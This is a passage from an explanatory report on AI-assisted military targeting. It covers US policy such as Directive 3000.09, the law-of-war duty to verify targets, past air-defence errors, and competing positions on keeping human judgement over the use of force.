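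Officials examined the underlying information only shortly before the planned boarding, according to TechRadar. Accounts differ on what they discovered first. The Straits Times reports that they found the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, while Engadget says they learned that the report was AI-generated. Preparing to board a ship takes much longer than firing at an approaching aircraft. The commanders could still recall their forces after the planes had taken off, but an air-defence crew cannot undo a mistake it discovers after the interceptor hits.

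But time alone does not explain why the error was caught, since the reviewers in the Minab case had at least a day or two. The ship case involved a single operation that could have led to a fight with China, so officials had a strong reason to go back to the original evidence. The school was one of more than 1,000 entries on a list. A reviewer could have compared a current satellite image with an old one in a few minutes, but first needed a reason to pick that entry.

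## Rules that require human judgement over force

The Pentagon already had a policy on human judgement over weapons when US missiles hit the school in Minab, but it probably did not cover Maven. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It requires these systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

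The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. In early December 2026, the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version. An unpublished update is possible, since NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it.

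### What the directive requires

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association pointed out that the Pentagon had left the phrase as unclear as it was in the 2012 version. CNAS (2023), a think tank, noted that the phrase had been central to the US position in UN talks on autonomous weapons. Allied wording is no more exact. NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. A flexible standard has some merit, because firing an interceptor at a missile calls for less deliberation than bombing a house. But without a definition, it is hard to show that any system fails to meet the standard.

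The standard also concerns what a system allows operators to do, regardless of what they actually do. A console can allow an operator to exercise judgement even if the operator has 20 seconds and spends none of them examining the evidence. The directive's detailed requirements are more useful because each could inform one or more of Lee and See's three bases of trust.

| Requirement | Basis of trust |
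|---|---|
| Realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts, and monitoring for changes that call for new tests | Performance |
| An interface that trained operators readily understand, which shows what they must do, what the system will do, and the system's status | Process |
| Technology and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain | Process |
| AI with "explicit, well-defined uses", and commanders who use each system as its designers and testers intended | Purpose |
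| Training in how the system works, what it can do and where its limits lie | All three |

Some of these requirements address failures in the earlier shootdowns. An interface that showed what the system would do next might have warned the Patriot officer in 2003 that readying a launcher would make it fire. With reliable feedback on system status, the *Gettysburg*'s crew would have known that their IFF was faulty.

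Testing can improve a crew's calibration only if the crew learns the results. The directive requires training that covers a system's limitations, but it doesn't require anyone to tell operators how often the system's labels are wrong. Even a correct error rate from a test range would not give them the probability that a label is right when the share of hostile aircraft is different.

The directive also sets a weaker test for operators than for weapons. It provides for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for a weapon's autonomous functions, but sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that operators must catch. The armed services must certify that operators have received training, but the Patriot unit tested in 2006 had completed its scheduled training and its crews still fell short of the required performance.

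It is uncertain how well the Pentagon follows its own policy. The directive requires AI in weapon systems to be consistent with the department's Responsible AI strategy, but 29 of the 64 actions in that strategy's plan were unfinished as of April 2026, according to UA.News' *GAO*, which relays a Defense News article on a report by Congress's auditors. The auditors also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so these answers don't prove that anyone broke the directive. But if nobody monitors an aid in use, operators' knowledge of its performance will go out of date.

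### Does it cover an aid that only recommends?

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find possible targets, point them out and rank them. The directive therefore covers a recommending aid built into a weapon system. By these definitions, a Patriot battery seems to be semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode and autonomous but operator-supervised in automatic mode.

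The directive probably does not cover a separate targeting program. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", along with cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines and several kinds of munition. Its definition of a weapon system, taken from the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, is a weapon together with the related equipment it needs. A crew can fire a Tomahawk without Maven, so the more natural reading leaves Maven out, although one could argue that it is related equipment. On that reading, the directive oddly covers a "hostile" label on a Patriot console but not a ranked list that shapes a thousand strikes.

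CSIS's paper argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole AI-enabled kill chain, including software that selects targets, as a weapon system. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would instead extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that materially influence target development or recommend engagements, according to Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Either change would help most if it also required tests of the people who use the software. The directive binds only the Defense Department, as the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic points out, so a CIA drone strike would still fall outside it.

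### The push for speed

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda that together set a "wartime-speed" agenda for AI, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. One aim was to make the department an "AI-first" fighting force. The targeting doctrine revised in April goes further. According to NDTV, it describes current practice as a person initiating actions, describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and states that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

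The same doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, whose story NDTV carried, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The department has still kept pressing for speed. At the end of September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and complained that war was changing faster than the process to support it, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Straits Times). By 2 December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

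At a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, on 16 September 2026, witnesses challenged the reassurance that a human is in the loop. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that they warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The experiments support this warning. A record of who gave final approval can't show whether that person could tell a sound recommendation from a bad one.

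### What the law of war asks of an attacker

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the targets are military. When choosing weapons and methods, they must take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The protocol doesn't mention automation. The United States has not ratified it, but Hudson summarises similar duties in customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined.

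Governments generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances. The duty therefore demands more when there is more time. A Patriot crew with ten seconds may be unable to make another check, while staff who hold a target file for two days can compare satellite images. Knowing that an aid is right 90 percent of the time doesn't satisfy the duty if another check is practicable. Because the duty falls on planners as well as on whoever approves the strike, a command has to justify limiting its reviewers to 20 seconds.

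The protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it sets no probability at which doubt begins. Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and there are at least four views about who should decide and when.

### Keep human approval and support it

An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, describes a hypothetical enemy commander. Intelligence has located him, a strike would be lawful, and he is about to move. But he is also in secret ceasefire talks, which killing him would almost certainly end. Software could identify him perfectly without settling whether to strike. The article argues that a person has to weigh such considerations and answer for the outcome, and that militaries should redesign oversight so that people can do this faster. It suggests using a second AI to challenge each targeting recommendation on legal, ethical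 and strategic grounds.

This position assumes that people can learn to tell good advice from bad, given suitable displays, training and time. The pilots who saw an aid's changing confidence did better, and so did the chatbot users who received payment and feedback. But after more than a decade of Patriot reforms, Hawley doubted that any training could prepare crews to step in within seconds. Human approval is therefore easier to justify for planned strikes than for missile defence.

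Critics reply that approval becomes a formality at the speed AI allows. The article itself calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds per decision, which assumes that one team handles every strike in turn. Twenty teams working in parallel would have nearly 29 minutes for each, and more if they started before the war. The critics' argument against the second AI is stronger. Reviewers may assume a strike is cleared when the second AI flags nothing, as some Centcom staff reportedly did with Maven, and it will miss the same errors as the first if both use the same database.

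### Set limits before the engagement

If nobody can judge well in ten seconds, commanders can judge days earlier. They can decide where, when and against what a system may fire, and how certain the target identification must be. That gives them time to look up civilian flight schedules, ask engineers about error rates and argue about how many missed missiles they would accept to avoid one wrongful kill. Automated air defences already operate within a narrow range of conditions that people set in advance. The directive requires something similar of all the weapons it covers. They must complete an engagement within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or get further input from the operator.

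When limits are set early, the commander rather than the operator has to judge how far to trust the aid, which means predicting how it will perform in conditions nobody has yet seen. With the aid from the earlier example and a firing threshold of 83 percent, a commander could reasonably authorise automatic fire during a raid in which half of all contacts are hostile. Once the hostile share drops below about 22 percent, the same permission leads to unjustified shots. The permission therefore has to end with the raid, which requires someone to recognise that the raid is over.

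A bad limit also spreads one person's mistake to every crew that follows it, as happened in 1988 when US ships were ordered to label all contacts from Iran "assumed enemy". Commanders can reduce this danger by giving each limit an expiry time and testing it against recorded civilian traffic before crews use it. Neither precaution takes time during the engagement. But commanders can't anticipate everything, such as a broken transponder on a friendly jet, so limits reduce the number of judgements left to the crew without eliminating them.

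### Prohibit uses that leave no time to judge

In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Anna Hehir (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, argues that algorithms detect patterns without understanding context, so they can't recognise a surrender or the value of hesitating. She says people defer to the software and can't keep up with the number of targets. She also argues that the law weighs civilian harm strike by strike, so a military could carry out 1,000 individually lawful strikes in a day and kill thousands of civilians. She wants legally binding rules, meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, and clear human responsibility for every targeting decision. She says 130 governments support a binding instrument on such weapons.

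The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and strikes targets without human intervention. In 2021 it recommended banning two kinds: those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force against people. For all others it recommended limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use, along with human supervision that allows timely intervention.

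The ICRC's proposed ban would therefore not apply to Lavender or Maven as long as people really select the targets, and it would leave most missile defence to regulation. According to Hudson, the ICRC's separate recommendations for military AI in general include reviews after attacks, and re-testing or suspending a system when doubts arise about its reliability or legality. Hudson himself proposes automatically suspending a system from comparable missions after credible evidence of grave civilian harm. That would at least force an organisation to learn from an error, which reviewers cannot do if they never hear the outcome of a strike.

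A ban rests on the assumption that below some amount of time, people can't judge an aid's advice, whatever their display or training. That is plausible, but the experiments don't establish where the limit is, and it depends on the task. Checking an aircraft's altitude takes a few seconds, while establishing that a man belongs to an armed group can take days. Governments could test reviewers with planted errors at the intended speed, and forbid the use if they catch too few, instead of setting a minimum number of seconds. Opponents object that an enemy may not accept the same ban. That objection is somewhat persuasive for defence against drones and missiles, but much less so for strikes on people in their homes, where the attacker chooses the pace.

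### Let machines decide where delay costs more lives

In a mass missile attack, requiring human approval can lead to the deaths of the people it is meant to protect. While the crew confirms one track, others get closer, and the crew may have no information beyond what the radar and software already provide. Defenders of faster decisions can point out that the directive allows for this by waiving its special senior review for supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against urgent or mass attacks, though its rules on testing, training and interfaces still apply.

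A human check is worthwhile if the wrongful shots it prevents would do more harm than the extra missiles it lets through. Suppose that in a raid by 100 missiles, an automatic system would fire on two friendly aircraft. A human check stops one of those shots but lets three extra missiles through. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is five times as bad as letting a missile through, the check prevents 5 units of harm and causes 3, so the crew should keep it. In a raid by 500 missiles, with the same friendly traffic and the same share of missiles getting through because of the check, it would still prevent 5 units of harm but would let 15 extra missiles through, so the crew should drop it.

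Under this position, most of the calibration falls to the organisation rather than the operator, because the organisation has to know both figures before it removes the check. The same calculation weighs against automatic fire when there are few missiles and many friendly aircraft, as over Iraq in 2003. It also doesn't justify hurrying strikes on buildings, because a delay there seldom lets a missile through.

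Officials can easily extend the argument beyond missile defence. A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons, and requires anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo covers approvals for getting equipment to units and does not change the rules on operational use. If commanders applied the same principle to individual shots and required a written explanation only for refusing to fire, operators would have a reason unrelated to the aid's accuracy to accept its recommendations to fire.
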